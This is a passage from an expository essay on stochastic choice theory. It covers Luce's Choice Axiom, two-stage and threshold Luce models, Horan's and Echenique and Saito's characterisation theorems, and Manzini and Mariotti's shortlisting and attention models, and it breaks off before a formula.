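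Modern statements of the Choice Axiom usually omit the second clause, which Luce described in 2008 as "often ignored". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, for example, give only the product formula and list the positivity of pairwise choice probabilities as a separate assumption. The omission makes no difference as long as that assumption holds, because the second clause then never applies. If the assumption fails, the formula alone leads to exclusion by rank, the model that Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues study. Luce's two clauses together are less restrictive.

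Luce's monograph follows its famous theorem, which does not allow zero probabilities, with one that does. This second theorem assumes the Choice Axiom, a transitivity condition and a condition on how the options are connected. But it provides utilities only for menus in which no option dominates another, and Horan objects that such menus are unlikely to arise in real data. He also complains that most of the recent papers on zero probabilities overlook the theorem.

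To complete Luce's approach, Horan adds the *Quadruple Product rule*. Take four different options x, y, z and w, arranged in a ring so that each is comparable to its two neighbours. Write r(x, y) for the odds of x against y when only those two are available. The rule requires the odds around the ring to multiply to 1:

r(x, y) × r(y, z) × r(z, w) × r(w, x) = 1.

If the person chooses once from each of the four pairs, her choices are as likely to go around the ring in one direction as in the other. This equality is Cyclical Independence for one kind of cycle. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* interprets such equations to mean that violations of transitivity are not systematic.

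Horan proves that a stochastic choice function is a two-stage Luce model if and only if it satisfies the full Choice Axiom and the Quadruple Product rule. He also proves that any general Luce model satisfying the full Choice Axiom is a two-stage Luce model. So if we know that some utilities fit a person's choices, the full Choice Axiom is enough to show that she excludes options by a strict partial order.

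### Why the Choice Axiom needs the product rule

One of Luce's examples of a clearly inferior option was a gamble that offers a smaller chance of the same prize. Suppose someone can choose one of four raffle tickets.

| Ticket | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| x | weekend in Rome | 40% |
| y | weekend in Paris | 40% |
| z | weekend in Rome | 30% |
| w | weekend in Paris | 30% |

She never takes z when x is available, or w when y is available. As with the four fruit baskets, the other four pairs are comparable and form a ring, x–y–z–w–x. Suppose her odds are 2 to 1 for x against y, and even for the other three pairs in the ring.

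Any menu of three or four tickets contains a dominated one, so the second clause of the Choice Axiom determines her choices from it. She discards z from {x, y, z} and chooses x with probability 2/3. She discards z from {x, z, w} and is equally likely to choose x or w. She discards z and w from the menu of all four tickets, in either order, and again chooses x with probability 2/3. The first clause applies only to pairs, where it holds trivially because S must equal T. Her choices therefore satisfy the Choice Axiom.

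But no utilities fit these choices. Her odds in the pair {x, y} require u(x) to be twice u(y), while her odds in the other three pairs require u(y) = u(z) = u(w) = u(x). Her choices violate the Quadruple Product rule. She takes x over y, y over z, z over w and w over x with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12, but makes the four opposite choices with probability 1/24. Horan's own example has the same structure.

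The problem cannot occur with three options that are all comparable to one another. The first clause then applies to the menu of all three, so the odds between any two are the same in that menu as in the pair. If the probabilities in that menu are a, b and c, the odds around the cycle are a/b, b/c and c/a, which multiply to 1. Luce proved this in 1959, and he and Patrick Suppes later called it the *Product rule*. With the four tickets, no menu of three or more consists entirely of comparable options, so the odds in different pairs don't have to be consistent.

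Longer rings need no extra condition. Suppose five options a, b, c, d and e form a ring in which each is comparable only to its neighbours, and a and c are neighbours. Then either a or c dominates the other. We can assume that a ≫ c, since the argument for c ≫ a is the same with every relation reversed.

- Between a and d, it must be that a ≫ d. If d ≫ a, then d ≫ c by transitivity, but c and d are neighbours.
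- Between b and d, it must be that b ≫ d. If d ≫ b, then a ≫ b, but a and b are neighbours.
- Between b and e, it must be that b ≫ e. If e ≫ b, then e ≫ d, but d and e are neighbours.
- Between c and e, it must be that c ≫ e. If e ≫ c, then b ≫ c, but b and c are neighbours.

Now a ≫ c and c ≫ e, so a ≫ e. But a and e are neighbours, so the ring is impossible. A similar argument works for longer rings. Any ring of five or more options therefore contains two comparable options that are not neighbours, and joining them splits the ring into two shorter ones. If the odds multiply to 1 around each shorter ring, they also multiply to 1 around the original, because the odds between the two joined options appear once in each direction and cancel. Repeating this leaves only rings of three or four options, which the two product rules cover.

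The rest of Horan's proof uses only the Choice Axiom. To show that dominance is transitive, suppose x ≫ y and y ≫ z. Deleting z from {x, y, z} leaves {x, y}, from which the person always chooses x. Deleting y leaves {x, z}. Under the axiom's second clause, neither deletion changes the probability of x, so she must also always choose x from {x, z}.

In a larger menu, we can delete dominated options one at a time. An undominated option dominates each of them, and we never delete undominated options, so we end with the same undominated set B in any order. The product formula applies to B. If the decision maker never chose some x in B, the formula p(x, B) = p(x, {x, y}) × p({x, y}, B) would make the probability of choosing from {x, y} zero for every other y in B, and she would choose nothing at all. So every option in B has a positive probability. By the same formula, the odds between two options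 in B equal their odds when only those two are available.

Like the fruit baskets, the raffle tickets do not form an interval order, because an interval order would require x ≫ w or y ≫ z. If dominance is an interval order, every ring of four contains a comparable pair of opposite options, and the Quadruple Product rule follows from the Choice Axiom. This also holds for semiorders, which are interval orders. Luce's own transitivity condition has the same effect, so his approach does not need the rule.

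Horan considers his conditions more intuitive than Cyclical Independence, which covers cycles of any length through any menus. The Quadruple Product rule involves only pairs, and ten options form at most 630 rings of four. However, his conditions do not characterise the general Luce model, because people whose first stage follows no dominance relation, such as the diner, violate the Choice Axiom.

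### The complaint that Luce's zeros were artificial

According to Horan, when the monograph first appeared, critics thought Luce had handled zero probabilities in a "distinctly artificial manner", a phrase found in a 1965 survey by Luce and Suppes. The criticism is understandable, because the Choice Axiom switches formulas when a pairwise probability is zero, and readers in 1959 had no model of a decision-maker for whom that would make sense.

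Horan replies that the two-stage models supply one. If someone first discards the clearly worse options and then chooses among the rest by Luce's rule, her choices must satisfy both clauses. If they also satisfy Luce's transitivity condition, they fit a model in which a single utility scale underlies both stages. So the second clause is essential to a natural account of how people discriminate imperfectly between options.

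This is a good defence of the second clause, but the switch between the clauses is just as abrupt. If Alice sometimes chose wine and sometimes soda from that pair, all three drinks would be comparable, and the Product rule would require her to choose soda exactly one time in three, as under Luce's rule alone. If she chose soda over wine one time in twenty, no two-stage Luce model would fit, whatever the utilities and the dominance relation. The first stage can account for options she never chooses, but not for options she sometimes chooses but less often than Luce's rule predicts.

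### Inferring dominance and utility from choices

A person's choices from pairs show which options dominate others and let us predict her choices from every larger menu. We first discard any option that always loses to another option on the menu when the two are paired. The odds between any two remaining options are the same as when she chooses between just those two. With ten options, the 45 pairs therefore determine her choice probabilities in all 968 larger menus.

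As in the construction of the utilities, multiplying the odds along a chain of comparable options gives the ratio of the utilities of the options at its two ends. The chain from wine to beer to soda gives 3/2 × 4/3 = 2, so wine has twice the utility of soda. This means that wine's odds against beer, 3 to 2, are twice soda's odds against beer, 3 to 4. The ratio doesn't give the odds of Alice choosing wine over soda, since she always takes the wine.

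The ratio also has testable consequences. Suppose Alice discovers cider, which is comparable to the other three drinks, and she chooses wine over cider with odds of 6 to 5. Her odds of choosing cider over soda must then be 5 to 3, because the chain through cider has to give the same ratio of 2 as the chain through beer. Any other odds would be inconsistent with the model.

The utility ratio between options that are not linked remains undetermined. Suppose Alice drinks tap water only when nothing else is available. Water is then not comparable to any other drink, and its utility could be 0.001 or 1,000 without affecting her choices. We can't even tell from her choices whether wine has a higher utility than water.

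All the utilities lie on one scale only if every two options are linked. Echenique and Saito call their version of this condition *Richness*, and Horan calls his *Linked domain*. The 401 cups of coffee satisfy it because the drinker cannot tell any cup from the next and neither dominates the other. Luce made a slightly stronger assumption, which he thought reasonable when the options differ in small physical steps.

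Horan stresses that linking every pair of options by a chain of comparable options also restricts dominance strongly. He compares this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to make a difference, but eventually the heap is gone. If one option dominates another and such a chain connects them, comparability cannot be transitive. But comparability is always transitive under exclusion by rank, so the utilities can share a single scale only if all the options have the same rank, in which case the person never excludes anything.

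## Dominance as a large enough gap in utility

Alice never chooses soda when wine is available, and wine has twice the utility of soda. The two-stage model does not connect these facts, because dominance can be any strict partial order, whatever the utilities are. A simpler model assumes that she discards soda because wine's utility is so much higher. The same utilities then determine both which drinks she discards and how often she chooses each of the others.

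Two models are based on this idea. Echenique and Saito use one threshold for all options, while Horan lets the threshold vary along the utility scale.

### One threshold for every option

In Echenique and Saito's threshold model there is a number α, zero or greater, and x dominates y exactly when u(x) > (1+α)u(y). The first-stage set is therefore

c(A) = {y in A : (1+α)u(y) ≥ u(z) for every z in A}.

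If α is 0.8, the person discards an option whenever another available option has a utility more than 80% higher. If α is zero, she keeps only the options with the highest utility and is equally likely to choose any of them. If α is large enough, she never discards anything and follows Luce's rule alone.

On the logit scale, the ratio threshold becomes a difference: x dominates y when v(x) − v(y) is greater than log(1+α). This constant is the threshold δ of Scott and Suppes. In the theory of semiorders, a theorist can choose any of the many utility scales that give the same dominance relation. In the two-stage Luce model, the odds between comparable options measure the utilities, which Echenique and Saito regard as a considerable simplification.

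We can also use the odds to estimate roughly where the threshold is. Alice sometimes takes beer over wine, whose utility is 1.5 times as high, so 1+α must be at least 1.5. She never takes soda over wine, whose utility is twice as high, so 1+α must be below 2. Cider, which she discovered later, has a utility of 5 and is comparable to soda, which has 3, so 1+α must be at least 5/3. Any value of 1+α that is at least 5/3 and below 2 gives the same choices among the four drinks.

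The model also restricts the utility of tap water, Alice's last resort, whereas the two-stage model leaves that utility undetermined. Soda, with a utility of 3, must dominate water by the same threshold that applies to all other options, so if 1+α is 1.8, water's utility must be below 3/1.8, or about 1.67.

A constant threshold rules out small positive probabilities in choices between two options. If y survives alongside x, then u(x) is at most (1+α)u(y), so the person chooses y from the pair with probability at least 1/(2+α). Alice treats a utility ratio of 2 as large enough for dominance, so for her this bound is more than 1/3. The model could not fit if she also took some new drink over another one time in four, because then a ratio of 3 would be too small for dominance.

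The 401 cups of coffee show how sharp the threshold is. Suppose each cup has 1.01 times the utility of the next, slightly sweeter one, and the threshold 1+α is 1.65. The drinker chooses the first cup over the second 50.2% of the time, and over the fifty-first, which has half a cube more sugar, 62% of the time. But she always chooses the first cup over the fifty-second. An extra hundredth of a cube reduces her probability of choosing the sweeter cup from 38% to zero, which is hard to believe of a real coffee drinker. A higher threshold makes the jump smaller. If 1+α is 99, the smallest positive probability in a pair is 1%, but then she discards only options that she would choose less than 1% of the time under Luce's rule alone.

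### Path Monotonicity

A single threshold fits only if the utility ratio in every dominated pair is larger than the ratio in every comparable pair. Echenique and Saito turn this into an axiom about choices. Write x ≥ y if the person chooses x from the pair {x, y} at least half the time. A *path* from x to y is a sequence of options z₁, z₂, …, zₛ that begins with x, ends with y and meets two conditions:

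- No option on the path dominates the one before it.
- If any option on the path dominates the one after it, then zᵢ ≥ zᵢ₊₁ at every step.

The *intensity* of a path is the product of the odds along it,

d(z₁, …, zₛ) = r(z₁, z₂) × r(z₂, z₃) × … × r(zₛ₋₁, zₛ),

where r(x, y) is the odds of x against y in the pair, and is infinite if x dominates y. *Path Monotonicity* requires that, for any path z₁, …, zₛ from x to y and any path z′₁, …, z′ₜ from x′ to y′,

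if x ≫ y, and x′ and y′ are comparable, then d(z₁, …, zₛ) > d(z′₁, …, z′ₜ).

The gap between an option and one it dominates must be larger than the gap between any two comparable options, whichever paths we use to measure the gaps.

For Alice, the path from wine through beer to soda has intensity 3/2 × 4/3 = 2. This is larger than the highest odds in any comparable pair, which are 5 to 3 for cider against soda. The second condition on paths excludes the route from beer up to wine and down to soda. Its intensity would be 2/3 times infinity, even though beer and soda are comparable. Without the condition, Alice would violate the axiom even though a constant threshold fits her choices.

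Echenique and Saito prove that a stochastic choice function fits their threshold model if and only if it satisfies Path Monotonicity and the four axioms of the two-stage model. The threshold model satisfies Path Monotonicity for two reasons. First, the intensity of a path without dominance steps is the utility of its first option divided by that of its last, which is more than 1+α if the first dominates the last. Second, a path with a dominance step has infinite intensity, but it cannot connect two comparable options. Utility never rises along such a path, and the dominance step alone lowers it by a factor of more than 1+α, so the first option dominates the last.

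The converse starts by deriving a transitivity condition that combines dominance with ordinary preference:

- if x ≫ y and y ≥ z, then x ≫ z;
- if x ≥ y and y ≫ z, then x ≫ z.

Suppose x ≫ y and y ≥ z, but x does not dominate z. Since dominance is transitive, z must be comparable to both x and y. The path x, y, z has infinite intensity and connects x to z, which are comparable, while the path x, z, y has finite intensity and connects x to y, which x dominates. Path Monotonicity requires the second path to have the larger intensity, which is impossible. The proof of the other half is similar.

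Together with Cyclical Independence, this condition makes the relation ≥ transitive, so we can list the options from best to worst. We choose 1+α between the largest intensity of a comparable pair and the smallest intensity of a dominated pair, measured along the list. We then give the best option a utility of 1 and work down. If an option is comparable to the one above it, the odds between them determine its utility. If the one above dominates it, we choose any utility low enough that their ratio exceeds 1+α. The utility ratio of any two options is the product of the ratios of neighboring options from one to the other, so it is above 1+α when one dominates the other and below it when they are comparable.

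Exclusion by rank fits this model because utilities in different ranks have no common scale, so we can set them as far apart as we like. The four-star Astoria and Bristol had utilities of 3 and 1, and the three-star Central and Dolphin had 2 and 1. The Bristol had a lower utility than the Central only because of the numbers we picked. If we divide both three-star utilities by ten and set 1+α to 3, each four-star hotel dominates each three-star hotel, and hotels with the same number of stars are comparable.

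### A threshold that varies along the scale

Ben has four places to go for lunch. When he chooses between two that are next to each other in the table below, he sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Between any other two, he always picks the one higher up.

| Place | Utility | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thai restaurant | 108 | [100, 120] |
| Pizzeria | 36 | [35, 110] |
| Deli | 30 | [28, 40] |
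| Canteen | 25 | [20, 32] |

No constant threshold on the ratio of utilities fits Ben's choices. He sometimes picks the pizzeria over the Thai restaurant, which has three times the utility, so 1+α must be at least 3. But he never picks the canteen over the pizzeria, which has only 36/25 = 1.44 times the utility, so 1+α must be below 1.44. The path from the pizzeria through the deli to the canteen has intensity 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, but it would have to exceed 3 to satisfy Path Monotonicity. A constant threshold on the difference in utility fails too, because the Thai restaurant and the pizzeria are comparable but differ by 72, while the pizzeria dominates the canteen with a difference of only 11.

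Ben's dominance relation is nevertheless a semiorder, so the theorem of Scott and Suppes guarantees that some set of utilities with a constant threshold reproduces it. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 would do so. But Ben's odds of choosing one restaurant over another fix the ratios of his utilities, and these utilities have the wrong ratios. He picks the Thai restaurant over the pizzeria three times in four, while utilities of 4 and 3 would have him pick it four times in seven.

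Horan's threshold model, which Horan published in *Stochastic semi-orders*, replaces the single threshold with an interval of positive utilities B(x) for each option x. One option dominates another when its interval lies wholly above the other's, so x ≫ y exactly when the lower end of B(x) is greater than the upper end of B(y). The person applies Luce's rule to the undominated options, using a single utility u(x) for each. Two conditions connect the intervals to these utilities:

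- u(x) lies in B(x);
- the intervals have the same order as the utilities. If u(x) > u(y), then neither end of B(x) is below the corresponding end of B(y), and at least one end is above it. Options with equal utility have the same interval.

The intervals in the table meet both conditions and reproduce Ben's choices. The Thai restaurant's interval overlaps the pizzeria's between 100 and 110 but is entirely above the deli's and the canteen's. The pizzeria's interval overlaps the deli's but starts at 35, above the canteen's upper end of 32. If all four places are open, Ben goes to the Thai restaurant with probability 3/4 and to the pizzeria with probability 1/4.

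In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan suggests interpreting u(x) as the option's average utility and B(x) as a prediction interval around it. Ben might know the canteen and the deli well but find the pizzeria unpredictable. Its lunches are usually only a little better than the deli's, but they could be as good as the Thai restaurant's, so he does not rule it out.

In Horan's model, the intervals have the same order as the utilities, so none can lie strictly inside another, and dominance is always a semiorder. This excludes the buyer with the unlabelled bottle of cider, because that bottle's interval contains the other three.

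Two special cases are Echenique and Saito's model, in which B(x) runs from u(x) to (1+α)u(x), and a constant difference δ, in which it runs from u(x) to u(x) + δ. Their predictions differ. For example, if δ is 2.5 and 1+α is 1.8, an option with utility 13 dominates one with utility 10 under the constant difference but is comparable to it under the constant ratio.

### Horan's theorem

Horan proves that a stochastic choice function fits his threshold model if and only if it satisfies two conditions from Luce's 1959 monograph. One is the original Choice Axiom, with both of its clauses. The other, *Luce transitivity*, requires that for any three options x, y and z, if p(x, {x, y}) and p(y, {y, z}) are both at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1, then p(x, {x, z}) = 1. Echenique and Saito call this condition Strong Dominance Transitivity, and it follows from Path Monotonicity, as shown above.

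For example, Alice always takes wine over soda. If she takes soda over lemonade at least half the time, she must always take wine over lemonade.

The Choice Axiom alone does not guarantee that any utilities fit, as the raffle tickets showed. Adding Luce transitivity does, because it implies the Quadruple Product rule. Suppose x, y, z and w form a ring in which neighbours are comparable, with x ≫ z and y ≫ w. If the person chooses z over w at least half the time, then x must dominate w. If she chooses w over z at least half the time, then y must dominate z. Both cases contradict the assumption that neighbours are comparable. So at least one opposite pair must be comparable, and the rule follows by splitting the ring into two triangles. The raffle tickets violate Luce transitivity. A 40% chance of a weekend in Rome dominates a 30% chance of one, and the buyer is equally likely to choose a 30%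 chance of Rome or a 30% chance of Paris, but the 40% chance of Rome does not dominate the 30% chance of Paris.

Luce transitivity also ensures that dominance is a semiorder and agrees with the utilities. Horan shows that these two effects can be separated with weaker axioms, which correspond to weaker links between the stages.

To compare the models' predictions, suppose Alice tries ginger ale and chooses soda over it with odds of 6 to 5, which gives ginger ale a utility of 2.5.

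| Pair | Two-stage Luce model | Horan's threshold model | Echenique and Saito's threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| wine, ginger ale | wine dominates, or comparable | wine dominates | wine dominates |
| cider, ginger ale | no restriction | cider dominates, or comparable | cider dominates |
| beer, ginger ale | no restriction | beer dominates, or comparable | comparable |

In Horan's model, wine must dominate ginger ale because it dominates soda, which Alice prefers to ginger ale. If beer dominates ginger ale, cider must too, because it has a higher utility than beer. In Echenique and Saito's model, we can determine all three pairs. We know from Alice's earlier choices that 1+α is at least 5/3 and below 2. The ratios of the drinks' utilities to ginger ale's are 2.4 for wine, 2 for cider and 1.6 for beer, so wine and cider dominate ginger ale and beer does not.

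*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* defines a still looser class, General Threshold Luce Models, in which the threshold can differ from menu to menu. An option survives if it falls short of the best available option by no more than the menu's threshold. If the person keeps x and discards y from some menu, x must have a higher utility than y in the second stage. Even these models cannot describe the diner who takes frog's legs as a sign of a good restaurant. He keeps chicken and discards steak from one menu but does the opposite with another, so each would need a higher utility than the other.

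### How demanding Luce transitivity is

Luce transitivity restricts only cases in which the person always chooses one option over another. The better-known *strong stochastic transitivity* also applies to other cases. It requires that if she chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, she chooses x over z at least as often as she makes either of those choices. This is more demanding in general, but Horan shows that the two conditions are equivalent when the Choice Axiom holds. If all three pairs are comparable, the odds of x against z are the product of the other two odds, which are both at least 1, so the product is at least as large as each of them. Luce transitivity covers the cases that involve dominance.

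People often violate strong stochastic transitivity, which is a problem for both threshold models. He and Natenzon (2023) describe a robust class of empirical findings in which it fails but *moderate* stochastic transitivity holds. The moderate version requires only that the person choose x over z at least as often as she makes the less frequent of the other two choices. They argue that many existing models, including Luce's, ignore how much options differ in ways other than quality. In the raffle example, a 40% chance of Rome is easy to compare with a 30% chance of Rome but hard to compare with a 30% chance of Paris, even if the buyer finds the two cities equally attractive.

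In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan concludes that such evidence undermines the models that require strong stochastic transitivity but has little bearing on those with weaker links between dominance and utility. Whether this is right depends on which violations people commit. If someone sometimes chooses each option from all three pairs, a violation contradicts the Product rule, so even the general Luce model cannot fit. A violation can count against the threshold models but not the looser ones only if the person always chooses the same option from at least one pair.

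### From choices to intervals

Luce transitivity concerns choices, while Horan's model also involves intervals of utilities. His proof connects the two through a condition that combines dominance with utility:

- if x ≫ y and u(y) ≥ u(z), then x ≫ z;
- if u(x) ≥ u(y) and y ≫ z, then x ≫ z.

We can call this *mixed transitivity*. In a separate theorem about orderings, Horan proves that a relation in which nothing dominates itself satisfies mixed transitivity if and only if some set of intervals represents it and meets the two conditions of his model.

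Mixed transitivity ensures that an option has higher utility than any option it dominates. If x dominated y but u(y) were at least u(x), the first line, with x in place of z, would imply that x dominates itself. The condition also limits how comparability can fail to be transitive. Comparability is not transitive for Alice's wine, beer and soda, and this is possible only because beer's utility is between the other two. Two drinks that are both comparable to a third, and both worse than it, must be comparable to each other. If one dominated the other, the third drink would also dominate the other, and so would not be comparable to it.

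We can therefore learn the order of the utilities from the zeros alone. Suppose we know only that wine dominates soda and that beer is comparable to both. If beer's utility were at least as high as wine's, beer would also dominate soda. If it were no higher than soda's, wine would also dominate beer. So beer's utility must lie strictly between theirs. Without seeing how often Alice chooses each drink, we can predict that she chooses wine over beer and beer over soda, each more than half the time.

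To prove the main theorem, we start with choices that satisfy the Choice Axiom and Luce transitivity. The Quadruple Product rule follows, so the choices fit a two-stage Luce model with some utilities. We need to show that these utilities and the dominance relation satisfy mixed transitivity.

Between two comparable options, the person more often chooses the one with the higher utility. When x ≫ y, we have to check that u(x) > u(y). Suppose some option z is comparable to both. The person must choose x over z more than half the time, since otherwise Luce transitivity would make z dominate y. The person must also choose z over y more than half the time, since otherwise x would dominate z. The odds of choosing x over z and z over y are therefore both greater than 1, so their product, u(x)/u(y), is too. Horan extends the argument to longer chains by induction.

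Suppose x dominates y and no chain of comparable options links them. Their utilities then have no common scale yet, and every option in x's group dominates every option in y's group. To see why, let w be comparable to y. Then w is not comparable to x, so one of them dominates the other. If w dominated x, it would also dominate y, so x must dominate w. Repeating this argument covers both groups. We can therefore multiply the utilities in the higher group by a number large enough to put them all above those in the lower group. The utilities now agree with both dominance and the frequencies of choice, so Luce transitivity becomes mixed transitivity.

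For a finite set of options, we can construct the intervals by having each B(x) run from u(x) to the highest utility of any option that does not dominate x. Under mixed transitivity, if an option dominates x, so does every option with at least as much utility. An option therefore dominates x exactly when its utility, which is where its interval begins, is above the upper end of B(x). If u(x) ≥ u(y), every option that dominates x also dominates y, so the upper ends have the same order as the utilities. Horan uses a longer construction that also works for countably infinite sets.

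For Ben's lunches, the short construction gives the intervals [108, 108] for the Thai restaurant, [36, 108] for the pizzeria, [30, 36] for the deli and [25, 30] for the canteen. These differ from the intervals in the table but lead to the same choices, so an observer can only put bounds on the intervals. For Alice, the lower end of wine's interval must be above 3, the utility of soda, and at most 6, the utility of wine.

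The other direction of the theorem is easier. Horan's model is a two-stage Luce model, so it satisfies the Choice Axiom. For Luce transitivity, suppose x dominates y and the person chooses y over z at least half the time. Then u(y) ≥ u(z), so the upper end of B(z) is no higher than that of B(y). Since B(x) lies wholly above B(y), it also lies wholly above B(z), so x dominates z. The case where the dominance is between y and z is similar.

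### Luce's two theories and his conjecture

In his 1956 paper on semiorders, Luce used *just noticeable difference functions*, which specify the smallest change in utility that a person would notice from any given level. The intervals in Horan's model play the same role, and Luce's 1959 rule applies to differences too small to notice. If every interval runs from u(x) to infinity, no interval lies wholly above another, and the 1959 rule applies to every menu.

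Using a separate semiorder to eliminate options before applying Luce's rule would also combine the two theories, but the semiorder could conflict with the utilities. Horan argues that his model is the right way to unify the theories because both axioms that characterise it come from Luce's monograph. This is a good reason to think the model is faithful to Luce, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

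The theorem also bears on a conjecture in Luce's monograph that choices satisfying the Choice Axiom must also satisfy Luce transitivity if a one-dimensional utility scale is to represent them. Luce never explained what he meant by such a representation, and Horan considers several possible meanings. If both stages must fit together as in Horan's threshold model, with intervals and utilities in the same order, the theorem implies that the conjecture is true.

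If each interval only has to contain the option's utility, the conjecture is false. To adapt Horan's counterexample, suppose beer has utility 3, wine 2 and soda 1, and wine dominates soda while the other two pairs are comparable. The intervals [1.5, 4] for wine, [1, 3.5] for beer and [0.5, 1.25] for soda contain these utilities and give the right dominance relation. But Luce transitivity fails, because the person chooses beer over wine three times in five and always chooses wine over soda, yet sometimes chooses soda over beer. It is doubtful whether this counts as a single scale, since wine's interval is higher than beer's but its utility is lower.

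*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) connects strong stochastic transitivity to a one-dimensional scale in a different way. If choice probabilities depend only on where options lie on the scale, and x is above y and y is above z, then the distance from x to z is at least as large as the distance from x to y or from y to z. On this reading, the conjecture hardly needs a two-stage model, because if someone always chooses x over y, and z is no higher than y, she must also always choose x over z.

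Horan finds it remarkable that Luce made the conjecture decades before anyone proposed the two-stage models that make it precise, and that the dominance relation it requires is the semiorder Luce had introduced in 1956. The argument from distances makes this less surprising, because Luce could have reached the conjecture by thinking only about pairs of options.

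## Manzini and Mariotti's two-stage models

Economists first gave axioms for two-stage choice to explain cycles, where a person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) proposed a procedure in which both stages are deterministic. In 2014 they published a model with a random first stage and a deterministic second stage, the reverse of the two-stage Luce model.

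### Shortlisting

Cycles are common in experiments. In an experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, which Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of subjects made at least one cycle among three options. Two criteria applied in a fixed order can explain a cycle, although no single ranking can.

Here, a *choice function* picks exactly one option from every menu. It is a *rational shortlist method* if two relations, P₁ and P₂, generate it as follows.

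1. From the menu, discard every option that another option in the menu beats under P₁. The rest form the shortlist.
2. Choose the one option on the shortlist that no other option on it beats under P₂.

Two options cannot beat each other under the same relation, but neither relation has to be transitive, and P₁ may leave many pairs unranked. The relations and their order are the same for every menu.

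For example, an arbitrator has to pick one of three ways to divide some money: a, b or c. Nobody is worse off under c than under a, and somebody is better off, so she rejects a whenever c is available. She then picks the fairest of the remaining divisions, and she considers a fairer than b and b fairer than c.

| Menu | Shortlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | a |
| b, c | b, c | b |
| a, c | c | c |
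| a, b, c | b, c | b |

Her choices from pairs form a cycle, although each step is reasonable. She also always picks a when only a and b are available, but picks b when c is added. The two-stage Luce model excludes this reversal.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function is a rational shortlist method if and only if it satisfies two axioms.

- *Expansion*: if the person chooses x from menu S and from menu T, she chooses x from the two menus combined.
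- *Weak WARP*: if she chooses x from {x, y} and from a larger menu T that contains both, she does not choose y from any menu that contains both and lies within T.

The second, Weak WARP, is a weaker form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the original axiom, once she has chosen x with y available, she never chooses y from a menu containing x. Suppose she chooses steak when the only other option is fish, and still chooses steak when the menu also lists a dozen pizzas. Under Weak WARP, she cannot choose fish when the menu lists steak, fish and three of those pizzas.

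Both axioms follow from the procedure. Suppose she chooses x from S and from T. Nothing in either menu beats x under P₁, so x is on the shortlist from the combined menu. Any other option on that shortlist is also on the shortlist from whichever of S and T contains it. She chose x there, so the other option does not beat x under P₂, and x survives both stages. For Weak WARP, suppose she chooses x from T. Then nothing in T beats x under P₁, so x is on the shortlist from every menu within T that contains it. Since x beats y under one of the relations, x eliminates y at one of the two stages.

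For the converse, we construct the relations from her choices. Let x beat y under P₁ if she never chooses y from any menu containing x, and under P₂ if she chooses x from {x, y}. Suppose she chooses x from S. Then nothing in S beats x under P₁, so x is on the shortlist, where it eliminates every option it beats under P₂. The two stages can fail to select x alone only if S contains an option z that she chooses over x from {x, z}.

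If nothing in S beat z under P₁, then for every other option y in S, she would choose z from some menu containing y. By Expansion, she would also choose z from the union of these menus, which contains S. She chooses z from {x, z} too, so Weak WARP would prevent her from choosing x from S. But she does choose x from S, so something in S must beat z under P₁ and keep it off the shortlist.

The procedure cannot explain a diner who chooses chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs but orders steak when all three are on the menu. These choices violate Expansion. Adding more criteria does not help. Manzini and Mariotti call a choice function *sequentially rationalizable* if some fixed list of relations, however long, generates it by successive elimination. Chicken wins each pair, so the first relation that ranks it against another dish must favour chicken, which eliminates that dish before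 the dish could eliminate it. Manzini and Mariotti also prove that every departure from maximising a single ranking involves either a cycle or an option, like the chicken, that wins every pair but loses in the larger menu, so sequential elimination can explain only departures that involve cycles.

Shortlisting therefore fits more deterministic choice patterns than the two-stage Luce model, which fits only the maximisation of a single ranking, but fewer than the general Luce model, which fits any such pattern.

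The first stage can also use a threshold. Suppose someone discounts payments by 20% for each year of delay, and rejects a payment if another is worth over $10 more after discounting. If more than one payment remains, she takes the largest. She chooses $100 today over $110 in a year, because the discounted values are $100 and $88, which differ by $12. If we postpone both payments by ten years, the values are about $10.70 and $9.40, so neither is rejected and she takes the $110. Manzini and Mariotti use this kind of rule to explain why people reverse their preferences when rewards are further away. The first stage is a semiorder, as in the threshold Luce models, but those models use the same utility in both stages, while here the second stage uses a different criterion.

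In *Two-Stage Threshold Representations* (2013), Manzini, Mariotti and Christopher Tyson let the threshold vary from menu to menu. The person keeps the options whose score on one criterion reaches the menu's threshold, then picks the best of them by a second criterion. The arbitrator's choices fit this procedure if a, b and c score 1, 2 and 3, the threshold is 2 when c is available and 1 otherwise, and the second criterion is fairness. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson prove that choices fit the procedure exactly when the first-stage separations revealed by those choices never form a cycle.

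### Attention filters

Shortlisting assumes that a person looks at every option and rejects some. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that it therefore cannot describe someone who is unaware of some options. In their model, a person chooses the best of the options she notices. The only restriction is that the set of options she notices must be an *attention filter*, meaning that it does not change when an unnoticed option becomes unavailable.

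This holds for a computer buyer who doesn't know that she is overlooking a model, and for someone who considers only the first page of search results. As Echenique and Saito note, it also holds for the options that survive dominance. It holds too for the woman who reads only the first two lines of any drinks menu, though no dominance relation can explain her choices.

Under this restriction, choices can reveal both attention and preference. If someone chooses x, and removing y changes her choice, she must have noticed y, so she prefers x to y. If the arbitrator chose this way, we could infer that she noticed c and prefers b to c, because removing c from the menu of three changes her choice from b to a.

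But we could not tell whether she prefers a or b. She may prefer a and overlook it when c is available, or prefer b and overlook it when only a and b are available. In an earlier draft of *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) use a similar example to argue for studying random choice. If she noticed each option at random, with a fixed probability, removing a would make her choose b more often if she prefers a, but would not change how often she chooses b if she prefers b.

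### Noticing options at random

The published model, from Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, has a strict ranking ≻ of the options and an attention probability γ(x), strictly between zero and one, for each of them. The person notices each available option independently with its own probability and takes the best one she has noticed. If she notices nothing, she takes a *default option*, such as leaving the shop without buying anything. The choice probabilities are

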